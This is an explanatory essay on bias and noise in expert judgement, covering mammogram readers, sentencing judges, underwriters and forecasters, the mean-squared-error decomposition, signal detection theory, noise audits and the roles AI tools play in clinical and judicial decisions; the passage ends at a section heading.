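# Bias and noise in expert judgement, and what they mean for decisions made with AI

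## Expert judgement, its two kinds of error, and where AI enters

Expert judgement is a trained person's assessment of a case that no fixed rule settles, such as a doctor's diagnosis, a judge's sentence, an underwriter's premium or an economist's forecast. Such judgements are subject to two kinds of error. Bias is error that leans in one direction on average, and noise is unwanted scatter among judgements of the same case. Psychologists have studied both since the 1950s, mostly in people working without machines. Hospitals, courts and public agencies now also use AI systems when making these judgements, and a system that reduces one kind of error can leave the other unchanged or make it worse.

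### Two readers, one mammogram

Breast screening in England shows how often two experts disagree about the same case. Two readers look at each woman's mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and each decides whether to recall her for further tests. In *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026) compared the two decisions for 401,682 women whose readers did not know each other's answer. The readers agreed on 93.6% of first screenings, largely because many mammograms are easy to clear. Both readers wanted to recall 5,179 of the women at their first screening, and only one reader wanted to recall a further 5,542, so when at least one reader wanted a recall, the two disagreed slightly more than half the time.

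Behind each decision lies a fact: the woman has breast cancer or she does not. That fact is the true value, the thing the judgement aims at, and error is the distance between the two. Quinn and colleagues counted a woman as having cancer if doctors found one at that screening, at the next one or in between. Of the 1,279 women at first screening who met this definition, both readers had recalled 687, one reader had recalled 131, and neither had recalled 461. (Some of the 461 cancers were probably invisible at the time, or had not yet begun, so it would be unfair to count them all as mistakes.)

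The 131 split decisions are noise, because two qualified readers gave different answers about the same image. The readers agreed on the 461 cases, but they could still share a bias. If readers generally overlook a certain kind of faint shadow, they will all miss the same tumours. Their errors on those images will lean one way, and a second reader who overlooks the same shadows will not correct them.

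Both errors are easier to picture when the judgement is a number. In *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, an interview with Sperling-Magro and Fusaro, strategy professor Olivier Sibony gives the example of several people estimating how long it will take to redo a kitchen. Nearly all of them guess too low, and the average shortfall is the bias. Their guesses also differ from one another, and that spread is the noise.

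In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* (2008), Molins, Macià and colleagues gave 28 radiologists in Spain the same 200 mammograms, 30 of them from women with cancer. Individual radiologists caught from 63% to 97% of the cancers and correctly cleared from 34% to 85% of the healthy women. The test was harder than daily work because the researchers chose many images that had already caused false alarms and provided no earlier mammograms for comparison. With only 30 cancers, luck also accounts for some of the range. But the radiologists who found more cancers often raised more false alarms too, which suggests that they differed in how readily they judged a mammogram suspicious as well as in how well they could read it.

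### Judgement, calculation and taste

Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist most closely associated with the study of bias and noise, compared judgement to measurement in an interview with UBS. A person making a judgement assigns something a value on a scale under uncertainty, whether that value is a probability, a size or a decision.

The uncertainty separates judgement from calculation. If two clerks add up the same column of figures and get different totals, they can find the mistake by redoing the sum, but rereading a mammogram is not guaranteed to reveal an error. Some judgements can be made more like calculations. The Apgar score, a short checklist for the health of newborn babies, replaced a doctor's impression with something close to a sum. Kahneman told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, that it removes almost all the noise among physicians.

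Judgement also differs from taste. Nobody wants all film critics to write the same review, so their disagreement is not an error. Sibony contrasts this with diagnosis, where if two doctors give the same patient different diagnoses, at least one must be wrong. The definition of noise includes the word "unwanted" to exclude differences of taste.

Somebody has to decide which variation in judgements is unwanted, and in criminal sentencing that is difficult. No test reveals the correct sentence for a robbery. Kahneman told Frueh (2022), in *Try to design an approach to making a judgment*, that many judges find even the suggestion of uniformity threatening, because in their tradition a just sentence is whatever an experienced judge determines with full knowledge of the case. Yet in an experiment with 208 American federal judges that he described to UBS, the average sentence for one case was seven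 years, and two judges picked at random differed by four years on average, a difference that a defendant who drew the harsher judge would be unlikely to accept as a matter of taste.

### Measuring scatter without knowing the answer

The sentencing experiment measured noise even though nobody knew the right sentence. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, explain why this is possible using the example of four teams at a shooting range. Team A's shots cluster on the bull's-eye. Team B's cluster just as tightly, but off to one side. Team C's scatter around the centre, and Team D's scatter around a point away from it. From the back of the targets, the holes are visible but the bull's-eye is not. Teams A and B look identical, while Teams C and D still look scattered, and an observer can measure the scatter as well as from the front.

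At an insurance company, Kahneman gave the same cases to a large number of underwriters and asked each to set a premium. He also asked the executives how far they expected two underwriters to differ. They usually said 10%, but he told Frueh that the actual figure was closer to 50%. People could see the problem without knowing the correct premium. Kahneman and his co-authors call this a noise audit, in which many experts judge the same cases independently and the auditor measures the spread.

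Measuring bias requires knowing the right answer. For the English mammograms, that meant following the women until their next screening, and even then the researchers had no later result for 4,641 of those at first screening. When the right answer never becomes known, researchers can sometimes estimate it. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory*, describe a study of professors' pay at Bowling Green State University in the 1970s. Forty-two faculty members assigned salaries to written profiles that left out the person's sex. The researchers worked out how each judge had weighed the information, applied those weights to 349 real colleagues, and compared the averages with what the university paid. They found a modest bias by sex, and the university adjusted some salaries. The estimate depended on the 42 judges' own views, however. If they had all undervalued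 the kind of work that women on the faculty more often did, the estimated salaries would have had the same bias as the actual ones.

So if a noise audit finds wide disagreement about a question with one right answer, some of the experts must be wrong. Close agreement is little evidence that they are right, because they could all be wrong in the same way, like Team B.

### From the 1950s to *Noise*

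Research on expert judgement took shape in the 1950s around clinical psychologists. In 1954 Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared clinicians' predictions with statistical ones and found the statistical ones better. A year later Kenneth Hammond asked how a clinician gets from the information to the verdict. In judgement analysis, the method that grew out of his work, one person judges many cases described by the same list of cues, and researchers fit an equation that predicts the person's verdicts. The equation reproduces the person's policy, and the variation it leaves unexplained reflects inconsistency, plus any subtleties of the policy that the equation is too simple to catch. Doherty and colleagues cite a 1976 study in which 16 managers who hired insurance agents followed their own policies only loosely, with correlations between a manager's verdicts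 and the manager's own equation ranging from 0.45 to 0.70.

Amos Tversky and Kahneman, who began working together in the late 1960s according to The Conversation, shifted attention to the direction of error. In their 1974 paper *Judgment under Uncertainty: Heuristics and Biases* they argued that people answer hard questions about probability and quantity with a few mental shortcuts, or heuristics, which are useful but fail in predictable ways. In anchoring, for example, people who see an arbitrary number before making an estimate tend to stay too close to it.

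This programme gave "bias" a second meaning, which still causes confusion. A psychological bias, such as anchoring, is a mechanism in one person's thinking, while statistical bias is the average error of a set of judgements. A psychological bias does not always produce a statistical one. If a whole team anchors on the same misleading figure, its estimates shift together, which creates statistical bias. If each member anchors on a different figure, the estimates scatter, which creates noise. Sibony told Sperling-Magro and Fusaro that he had often seen this in companies, where the effects of psychological biases were much more random than he had expected.

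The insurance underwriters led Kahneman to study noise late in his career. *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment*, which he wrote with Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, appeared in 2021. It argued that scatter does as much harm as bias (their squares add up to total error), and that researchers had written thousands of articles on bias but few that mentioned noise. Doherty and colleagues disputed the second claim, pointing out that Hammond's successors had studied inconsistency and disagreement for nearly seven decades without using the word "noise". In 2005 those researchers had run what amounts to a noise audit, in which federal investigators of American trucking companies independently set fines for the same invented violations and were surprised by how much the fines differed. Doherty and colleagues appear to be right that this work came first. The book contributed a common vocabulary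 and a simple test that an organisation can run on itself. Kahneman himself called the book premature, because much of its advice on reducing noise had not been tested directly.

### Three places for AI in a decision loop

A decision loop is the sequence of steps and people by which a case becomes a decision. AI can enter it in three ways.

In the most familiar arrangement, AI advises a human who makes the decision. American judges ruling on bail or parole, for example, may see a risk assessment tool's estimate of how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or offend again, but they are free to ignore it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, stress that good advice does not guarantee a good decision. A judge may have information that the tool lacks, such as signs of remorse, but may also react to things that ought not to matter, such as a defendant's demeanour or the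 judge's own fatigue. Even a very accurate estimate changes little if judges routinely disregard it, and the effects on actual rulings have so far been modest at most. Experts also take advice selectively. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), radiologists looking for blood clots in the lungs agreed with the AI in 97% of the cases it classified as negative and 84% of those it classified as positive.

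AI can instead decide while a human reviews. Since January 2026 people in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions through Doctronic, an AI service that covers about 190 medicines. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), doctors check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes to the pharmacy, and check the next 1,000 afterwards. The system then works alone and calls a clinician only when its own rules require it. The timing of the check matters because a doctor who must approve each renewal in advance still makes the decision, while one who reads it a week later can only correct mistakes. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended, and in most of the rest they wanted more information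 first.

The remaining possibility is for humans and AI to handle different cases or different steps. Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol argued for this in a 2025 editorial that RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) summarises. An AI system might prepare the patient's history before the radiologist reads the scan, draft the report afterwards, or clear the plainly normal scans so that the radiologist sees only the others.

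Real programmes mix these arrangements. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial in which the software decided whether one radiologist or two would read each mammogram, and also advised them on what to look for. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) examines a German programme in which the software tagged more than half of all mammograms as normal, but radiologists read those too. For images it rated highly suspicious, the software raised an alert only after a radiologist had called the image clear. Radiologists saw 2,233 such alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They also found 20 cancers in images the software had tagged as normal, which would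 have been missed at that screening if the software had cleared those images alone.

### Which error AI changes

Kahneman told Frueh in 2022 that algorithms have no noise, because they give the same answer whenever they get the same problem. In his view, their biases come from people, such as those who choose to measure crime by counting arrests, and are easier to spot because no noise hides them. This fairly describes a fixed formula, but it is less true of a chatbot that picks its words partly at random and may answer the same question in two ways. People also remain in the loop in all three arrangements, and they bring their own bias and noise. So in each case one has to ask which of the two errors the AI removes, which it leaves unchanged and which it adds.

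The same AI tool can reduce noise and create a risk of shared error. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, radiologists read X-rays of children with brittle bone disease, first alone and later with AI assistance. An index of agreement between the readers rose from 0.52 to 0.74 per examination, a large fall in noise, though some of it may reflect practice, since the assisted round came second. On 86 findings, at least five of the radiologists contradicted the AI. The radiologists were right about 76 of these, including 52 fractures that the AI had missed. If they had deferred to the AI each time, they would have agreed with one another even more, but they would all have missed those 52 fractures.

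## How bias and noise add up to total error

If an AI tool makes radiologists agree more often but leads them all into the same mistake, it has reduced noise and added bias. Whether patients benefit depends on how the two errors combine. For numerical judgements, we can work this out exactly with a few lines of algebra.

### The error equation

Statisticians usually measure total error by the mean squared error: they square each error and average the squares. Squaring stops overestimates from cancelling underestimates. It also gives large errors far more weight than small ones, so that one error of 8 counts as much as 64 errors of 1. The error equation is then

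mean squared error = bias² + noise²

where bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the errors, roughly their typical distance from that average. Kahneman told Nesterak that the equation is "completely trivial" and yet extremely important.

Mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared because each person's error is the sum of two parts: b, the team's average error, or bias, and d, that person's distance from the average. The squared error is therefore b² + 2bd + d², and each term can be averaged over the team. The b² term is the same for everyone, so it stays as it is. The 2bd term averages to zero because the distances above the average cancel those below it. The d² term averages to the variance, which is noise squared, since noise is the standard deviation. The true value affects only b, so a noise audit can measure scatter without it.

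Suppose five underwriters at an insurer price the same policy and set premiums that are too high by 1, 3, 5, 3 and 8, in hundreds of pounds. Their average error, the bias, is 4, and its square adds 16 to the total error. Their individual errors differ from that average by -3, -1, 1, -1 and 4, and the squares of these differences average 5.6, which is the contribution from noise. The total is 21.6, the same as the average of the five squared errors.

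The York underwriters make errors of -5, -1, 1, 3 and 7. Their average error is only 1, but the squared distances from it average 16, which makes the noise 4. Their total is 1 + 16 = 17. A manager who saw the ten premiums without knowing the right one would probably prefer Leeds, where the figures lie closer together, and would be wrong. (Both sums divide by five. Auditors who treat five experts as a sample from a larger staff divide by four when they estimate the variance, and the two sides of the equation then no longer match exactly.)

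The equation also shows which error to work on. If York halves its noise, from 4 to 2, its mean squared error drops from 17 to 5. If it removes all its bias but none of its noise, the error drops only to 16. Leeds gains more from removing its bias, which leaves an error of 5.6, than from removing all its noise, which leaves 16.

### What the squares assume

The equation implies that a team always reduces its total error by converging on its own average, even when that average is wrong. *Signal failure* (2021), Prospect's review of *Noise*, describes this as counterintuitive, because a spread of judgements probably includes the right one, which is lost if everyone gives the same wrong answer. In the Leeds example, if all five underwriters adopt the team's average, each is wrong by 4. Three of them become less accurate, including the one who was nearly right. But the squared error of the colleague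 who was wrong by 8 falls from 64 to 16, which outweighs the combined increase for those three.

The Leeds team's gain from removing noise therefore depends on squaring the errors. If a mistake of 8 does only eight times the harm of a mistake of 1, the team's average harm is 4 both before and after its judgements converge.

Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, proved that this difficulty is general. A measure of error splits cleanly if the bias and scatter terms add up to the total, the scatter term does not depend on the right answer, and the bias term depends on the judgements only through their central value. Among measures that treat over- and underestimates alike, only squared error splits cleanly, apart from versions of it that first re-express the scale (by taking logarithms, for instance). Absolute error does not, and neither does scoring answers as right or wrong. Some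 measures that treat over- and underestimates differently also split cleanly, including one that engineers commonly use to train AI classifiers, but they are a special family, and an organisation's real costs may not belong to it.

In practice, an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size seldom do equal harm, as *Noise* acknowledges. It gives the example, which Prospect also discusses, of a company estimating an elevator's maximum load. An underestimate wastes capacity, while an overestimate could kill people.

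Suppose five engineers each rate the capacity of a different elevator and make the York errors of -5, -1, 1, 3 and 7, in hundreds of kilograms. Any overestimate, however large, leads to an accident that costs 100, while an underestimate costs 1 for every 100 kilograms. Their errors cause three accidents and waste 600 kilograms of capacity, for an average cost of 61.2 per elevator. If the engineers all make their average error of +1 instead, the noise disappears and the mean squared error falls from 17 to 1, but all five elevators are now rated too high and the average cost rises to 100.

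Prospect's reviewer concluded that where errors are asymmetrical, variation might be a lesser evil than convergence. That is true in this case, but not because of the asymmetry alone. If the loss is 10 per unit of overestimate and 1 per unit of underestimate, converging lowers the average loss from 23.2 to 10. The noisy team did better because every overestimate past a threshold caused the same loss, whatever its size. Engineers who knew about such a threshold would also deliberately bias their ratings low. To prevent all accidents, the scattered team would have to lower every rating by 7 units, and the converged team by only 1. Low noise is therefore still worth having, provided that somebody can find the team's bias and correct it.

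More fundamentally, the equation requires a true value from which to measure error. *Noise* accepts that the equation does not apply to evaluative judgements, and *Prospect*'s reviewer asked what this leaves of the book's leading example, criminal sentencing. Sentencing can still be criticised as unfair, because similar defendants get different sentences. But without a true value, the equation cannot show that moving every judge towards the average would reduce total error.

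### Yes-or-no judgements

Many expert judgements are yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to recall a woman for further tests or detain a defendant. Researchers analyse these using signal detection theory, which separates a person's skill from their readiness to say yes.

The theory assumes that each mammogram gives the reader an impression somewhere on a scale from harmless to suspicious. Images with cancer look more suspicious on average, but impressions vary and the two groups overlap. The reader says yes whenever the impression passes a certain point, called the criterion. *Beyond detection rate* sets out the four possible results. If there is cancer, a yes is a hit and a no is a miss. If there is none, a yes is a false alarm and a no is a correct rejection.

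Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions the two groups leave, divided by the spread of impressions within each group. Impressions can't be observed directly, but *Challenging the fixed-criterion model of perceptual decision-making* gives formulas for calculating sensitivity and the criterion from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F. Sensitivity is z(H) − z(F), where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The criterion, c, is −(z(H) + z(F))/2. It is zero for a reader who favours neither answer and negative for one who favours yes.

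The table applies these formulas to four invented readers, each of whom sees 100 images with cancer and 100 without.

| Reader | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 84 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Eager | 93 | 31 | 2 | -0.5 |
| Reluctant | 69 | 7 | 2 | +0.5 |
| Noisy | 69 | 31 | 1 | 0 |

The eager and reluctant readers are as skilled as the balanced one, but their different criteria make one kind of mistake more common than the other. The eager reader makes 31 false alarms and 7 misses, while the reluctant reader makes 7 false alarms and 31 misses. A shifted criterion therefore acts like bias. The noisy reader has the same criterion as the balanced one, but this reader's impressions of similar images vary twice as much. This halves the reader's sensitivity and nearly doubles the mistakes, from 32 to 62, but false alarms and misses remain equally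 common.

If the eager and the reluctant reader work in the same clinic, their leanings cancel and the clinic as a whole has no bias. But even if the two formed identical impressions of every image, they would disagree about roughly 24 of the 100 cancers and 24 of the 100 healthy women, and a woman's result would depend on who read her scan. Variation in the criterion between people is noise. It also distorts the measurement of skill. An analyst who pooled the two readers' answers would calculate a sensitivity of about 1.8, although each has a sensitivity of 2.

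The same thing happens when one person's criterion drifts over time. In *A Bayesian hierarchical model of trial-to-trial fluctuations in decision criterion* (2025), Vloeberghs, Urai and colleagues simulated observers with identical skill. The usual formula gave a sensitivity of 1.09 when the criterion stayed fixed and a lower value when the criterion drifted, although the observers saw just as well. The drift also made the observers seem to favor whatever answer they had just given, because the criterion changed slowly and neighbouring answers tended to lean the same way. The simulation included no habit of repeating answers, though a psychologist could easily read one into the pattern.

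A tendency to say yes is not always a mistake. Vloeberghs and colleagues note that people shift their criterion in response to instructions, rewards and how common the target is. A screening service that considers a missed cancer worse than a needless recall will want its readers to be somewhat readier to recall patients. Bias then means a departure from the criterion the service has chosen. Differences between its readers are still noise, wherever it sets that criterion.

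### One psychological bias, two kinds of statistical error

Anchoring can produce either statistical bias or noise. Suppose that five underwriters would all price a policy correctly at 100 if left alone, but that any figure they have just seen pulls their estimate 40% of the way towards it. If all five have just read the figure 150 in a broker's letter, they all say 120. The bias is 20, the noise is zero and the mean squared error is 400.

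If each of them has instead just closed a different file, with premiums of 50, 75, 100, 125 and 150, they say 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120. The average is exactly right, so the bias is zero, but the noise is about 14 and the mean squared error is 200. Anchoring is equally strong in both cases, and only the arrangement of the anchors has changed.

In the second case, a company that checked only its average premium would find nothing wrong, even though anchoring had distorted the judgements of four of its five underwriters. Training them to resist anchors would improve their accuracy entirely by reducing noise. Something similar seems to have happened in the largest attempt so far to separate bias from noise in forecasts.

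### Bias, information and noise in forecasts

Forecasts have a further source of error, because even an unbiased and perfectly consistent forecaster cannot know the future. Heskes's version of the equation includes this error as a term that no judge can remove. The BIN model in *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) instead treats the uncertainty as missing information, some of which a better forecaster could obtain.

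They introduce the model with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and a forecaster gives the probability of two heads. With no other knowledge, the right answer is 0.25. A forecaster who learns the result of the first toss should say 0 after tails and 0.5 after heads. Those forecasts vary a good deal from round to round, but the variation is information because it is related to the outcome. A biased forecaster, who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time, will say 0.36 when knowing nothing else. A noisy forecaster, who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one, will also say 0 or 0.5, but these forecasts vary without any connection to the outcome.

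The model gives every event a hidden score, the sum of all the evidence that bears on it, and the event happens if the score is above zero. Each forecaster has a personal reading of that score. Bias is the difference between the average reading and the average score. Information is the covariance of the reading and the score, meaning how far they move together, and it runs from 0 for a forecaster who knows nothing to 1 for one who knows everything. Noise is the variance of the readings minus that covariance. It is narrower than the scatter in a noise audit, because two forecasters who have read different newspapers can disagree for good reasons, and the model does not count that part of their disagreement as noise.

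Satopää and colleagues applied the model to the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of volunteers forecast world events for a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence agency from 2011 to 2015. A typical question was whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011. The researchers used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). For forecasts made 30 days before each question closed, they estimated that removing all noise would cut a comparison group's score by roughly 50%, and removing all bias would cut it by about 25%. Supplying the missing information would account for the rest.

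These shares need careful interpretation because the three parts do not simply add up in this model. For example, a forecaster who has no information and whose forecasts jump at random between 0 and 1 has an expected Brier score of 0.5. If this person gets perfect information first, the score doesn't change because the forecasts are still random, and removing the noise then accounts for the whole improvement of 0.5. If the noise is removed first, the score falls to 0.25, and perfect information then brings it to 0. The researchers averaged over all possible orders, which here attributes three quarters of the improvement to noise. The method is fair, but it means that "half the error is noise" describes an average over hypothetical repairs, not a quantity that anyone could measure directly.

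The project randomly assigned some volunteers to a tutorial on probability, designed to reduce bias, which warned them against overconfidence, confirmation bias and neglect of base rates (how often events of that kind happen). Among people who worked alone, the tutorial improved the Brier score by an estimated 6.2% through lower noise and 0.8% through lower bias, while information did not change. Putting people in teams improved all three, and was the only one of the project's methods that clearly reduced bias. The "superforecasters", the top 2% picked each year, had a Brier score of 0.08, against 0.19 for untrained individuals. They also knew more, but the largest part of their advantage came from lower noise.

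The training result fits the anchoring example. People who neglect base rates may each go wrong in their own direction, and teaching them to begin from the same starting point reduces their scatter. But part of the result follows from how the BIN model defines bias and noise. Random scatter makes forecasts too extreme, so overconfidence counts as noise in the model, and "bias" means only a general tendency to put probabilities too high or too low. Training that corrected overconfidence would therefore count as noise reduction, whatever it was designed to do.

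The researchers later applied the model to ways of combining forecasts. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues) reports that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. This is what we would expect from the error equation, since averaging does not reduce a bias that the forecasters share.

### Whether noise is only bias that nobody has modelled

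Satopää and colleagues admit that their noise term may contain systematic effects that the model leaves out. They tested the method on simulated forecasts, and it recovered the known true values well. But the model has only one bias figure for each group. If one volunteer always expects too much change and another always expects too little, the model counts their consistent, opposite biases as noise.

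This suggests a broader objection, that all noise might turn out to be bias if someone studied it closely enough. The best argument for it comes from a neuroscience paper, *Not Noisy, Just Wrong* (Beck, Ma and colleagues, 2012). They imagine a politician who hires two polling companies, one that questions 900 people a week and another that questions 100. The politician should give the larger poll nine times the weight, but does not know the sample sizes and takes a plain average. If true support is steady at 60%, the properly weighted average will typically miss it by about 1.5 percentage points and the plain average by about 2.6. The extra scatter looks random, but it comes from a fixed rule that the politician applies every week. Beck and colleagues argue that most of the variability in people's behaviour in complex tasks arises in the same way, because people use a wrong model of the problem,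 which magnifies small accidental differences in what they see.

In *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality* (2016), Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues showed participants between 2 and 16 tilted patterns, about three a second, and asked which of two or three "decks" the sequence came from. Participants did worse than an ideal observer who added up the evidence correctly. Most of the shortfall arose while they were weighing and combining the evidence, and two-thirds of that portion matched no systematic departure from the ideal method. Poor eyesight could not explain the shortfall, because to make so many errors people would have needed to be unable to detect tilts of less than about 21 degrees. A direct test put their limit at 2.4 degrees. Careless answering could not explain it either, because the variability grew with the number of patterns.

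The objection is partly right. A third of the loss at that stage was systematic, and an observer without a good model of it would have mistaken it for noise. The rest looks like real imprecision, though it could still come from a rule that nobody has noticed. An experiment with tilted patterns also cannot settle the question for underwriters or doctors.

For the error equation it does not have to be settled. Noise in the equation is scatter around the average of some set of judgements, and the definition does not require the scatter to be random or unexplained. Go back to York and suppose that each underwriter makes the same error on every policy. The one who was 7 too high is always 7 too high. Taken one at a time, these five people have no noise at all, only biases of -5, -1, 1, 3 and 7, and the squares of those biases average 17. Taken as a team, they have a bias of 1 and noise of 4, and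 the total is again 17. The errors are identical in both accounts, and what differs is the set over which one takes the average. (If the five figures had come from one underwriter on five different days, the scatter would be that person's own inconsistency.)

Which set to use depends on who needs the answer. A manager who is retraining the underwriter with the error of 7 should treat it as a bias, because it is predictable and the underwriter can learn to correct it. A customer whose application may go to any of the five underwriters faces the team's noise. Kahneman told Nesterak that it makes no sense to blame noise for the error in a single judgement, since noise is a property of many judgements together. Even if the company discovered exactly why each of its York underwriters goes wrong, the premiums would remain as scattered as before until it acted on what it had found.

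## Three kinds of noise and how they are measured

The premiums of the York underwriters could differ for several reasons. One underwriter may charge more than the others for everything. Another may charge about as much as the others overall, but far more for restaurants and less for offices. Any of them may also price the same policy differently next month. The remedy depends on the reason. A company can tell an underwriter who is always expensive to lower all premiums by a fixed percentage, but that wouldn't correct the one who charges too much for restaurants, because that underwriter's average is already in line with the others.

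Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein gave these kinds of noise separate names. Level noise is variation in how harsh or generous people are on average. Pattern noise is variation in how they react to particular kinds of case, after one subtracts their average harshness. It is stable, so the underwriter who distrusts restaurants today will distrust them next year. Occasion noise is variation in one person's judgement of the same case from one time to another. (The book *Noise* also uses "pattern noise" as a wider term that takes in both "stable pattern noise" and occasion noise, as Los Angeles Review of Books' *Noise* explains. The arithmetic is easier to follow if the two stay apart.)

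### A worked example

Suppose judges A and B both sentence the same two offenders twice, with enough time in between that they have forgotten their first decisions. The table gives their sentences in years.

| Judge | Case | One day | Another day | Judge's average for the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| A | 2 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 13 | 15 | 14 |

The average sentence is 5 years for case 1 and 11 years for case 2. Noise is the scatter around each case's own average, so it doesn't include the gap between the two averages, which may exist because case 2 is the worse crime. The four sentences for case 1 differ from 5 by -2, 0, 0 and 2, and the squares of these differences average 2. The sentences for case 2 differ from 11 by -4, -2, 2 and 4, and their squares average 10. The average of 2 and 10 is 6, which is the square of the total noise.

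Level noise measures how much judges differ in their average judgement. Judge A's average is 6 years and Judge B's is 10, and the overall average is 8. Each judge's average is 2 years from the overall average, so level noise squared is 4.

If the judges differed only in general harshness, A would always be 2 years below the case average and B 2 years above it, so A would give 3 and 9 years and B would give 7 and 13. A actually averages 4 and 8, and B averages 6 and 14. Each of these figures is off by 1 year because B is especially severe on case 2 and A is less lenient than usual on case 1. Pattern noise squared is therefore 1.

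Finally, each sentence is 1 year above or below the judge's own average for that case, so occasion noise squared is also 1. The three squares, 4, 1 and 1, add up to 6.

They add up because each sentence is a sum. B's 15 years for case 2 is the average for the case (11) plus B's general harshness (2), B's particular severity towards this kind of case (1) and the effect of the day (1). Squaring the sum of the last three parts also produces products of one part with another, but these cancel in the average, as they did in the error equation. For instance, B's pattern is -1 on case 1 and +1 on case 2, so its products with B's general harshness are -2 and +2, which average to zero.

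The squares of the three kinds of noise add up to the square of the total, so the largest kind has a disproportionate effect on the total. In the example, total noise is about 2.4 years. Removing the occasion noise would reduce it only to 2.2 years, while removing the level noise would reduce it to 1.4.

### How a noise audit works

An organisation that wants these figures for its own staff can run a noise audit. It picks a judgement that many interchangeable employees make, such as pricing a policy, and prepares several cases. In the insurance company's audit, executives with underwriting expertise wrote the cases to be realistic, as Kahneman recalled in *Transcript* (2021), an interview on Barry Ritholtz's website. The employees then judge the cases independently. Kahneman told Nesterak that they should give a dollar figure or another specific prediction, since two people who both call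 a risk "high" may have very different premiums in mind.

The auditor can then compare the answers in pairs. On the podcast Freakonomics, Kahneman said that he measured the underwriters' noise by dividing the difference between two premiums by their average. If one underwriter quotes £800 and another £1,400, the difference is £600 and the average is £1,100, which gives 55%. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, 55% was also the median difference between the company's underwriters. (The 50% that Kahneman gave Frueh is a rounder version of this figure.) Its claims adjusters differed by a median of 43% on what to pay out for identical claims. The company's executives had expected 10%, which was also the median answer among 828 senior executives in various industries and would mean quotes of about £1,045 and £1,155. A gap more than five times as wide costs an insurer money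 because customers refuse the high quotes and accept the low ones.

The median difference between pairs does not show which kind of noise is responsible, so the auditor has to follow the steps of the worked example. The auditor averages each person's answers over all the cases, and the spread of those averages is the level noise. Subtracting the level noise from the total leaves a mixture of pattern noise and occasion noise, which the auditor cannot separate in an ordinary audit, where each expert sees each case only once.

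The two judges show why. Suppose an auditor collects one sentence per judge for each case, and A gives 3 and 9 years while B gives 7 and 13. B is 4 years harsher both times, so there seems to be no pattern noise. On different days, A might have given 5 and 7 and B 5 and 15. They would then agree on case 1 but differ by 8 years on case 2, and the squared pattern noise would appear to be 4. All of these sentences come from the table, where the true figure is 1. With hundreds of such judges and cases, the effects of particular days would even out and the auditor would correctly find a remainder of 2. But the data would look the same whether that 2 was all pattern noise, all occasion noise or half of each. The only sure way to tell is to give people the same case again, which is awkward because they may recognise it and repeat their first answer.

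### Sixteen invented offenders

The experiment with 208 American federal judges that Kahneman described to UBS comes from *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981). In autumn 1979, interviewers visited the judges in their chambers and showed them sixteen cards. Each card described a bank robbery or a fraud in seven facts, including the offender's age, criminal record, plea and role in the crime, and the amount of money involved. The judges could choose any combination of prison, supervision and a fine, and the interviewers asked how much time the offender should actually serve.

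Differences between the cases accounted for 45% of the variation in prison terms. Level noise, the differences in judges' general severity, accounted for 21%, and the remaining 34% came from judges reacting differently to particular cases. Based on the paper's sums of squares, level noise was about 2.7 years and the remainder about 3.4 years, around an average sentence of 7 years. Judges differed even more about the lesser penalties, where the facts on the cards explained only 1% of the variation in supervision and 4% of the variation in fines.

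Each judge saw each card once, so the 34% contains both pattern and occasion noise. The two can be partly separated because every judge sentenced eight robbers and eight fraudsters. If a judge is harder on robbers than other judges are across eight cases, a momentary lapse is unlikely to be the cause. Disagreement about how serious robbery is compared with fraud made up 11.7 of the 34 percentage points, and disagreement about how much a criminal record should count made up another 4.8. The four other facts for which Clancy and colleagues give figures contributed between 1.0 and 2.3 points each, but random scatter alone would give each fact a little over 1. So roughly two-fifths of the 34% looks like real pattern noise, and the rest could be either kind.

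Some of the noise came from disagreement about what a sentence is for. The interviewers asked each judge to name the main goal of four of the sentences, and a majority chose the same goal in only three of the sixteen cases. Judges who wanted to keep an offender off the streets tended to impose longer terms than those who hoped to rehabilitate the same offender. Judges who called themselves liberal also gave less prison time on average than conservatives, and southern judges gave more than others. The wider evidence persuaded Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback that such differences in philosophy were the main source of unwarranted disparity before federal sentencing guidelines took effect in the late 1980s.

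### The same scan, three weeks later

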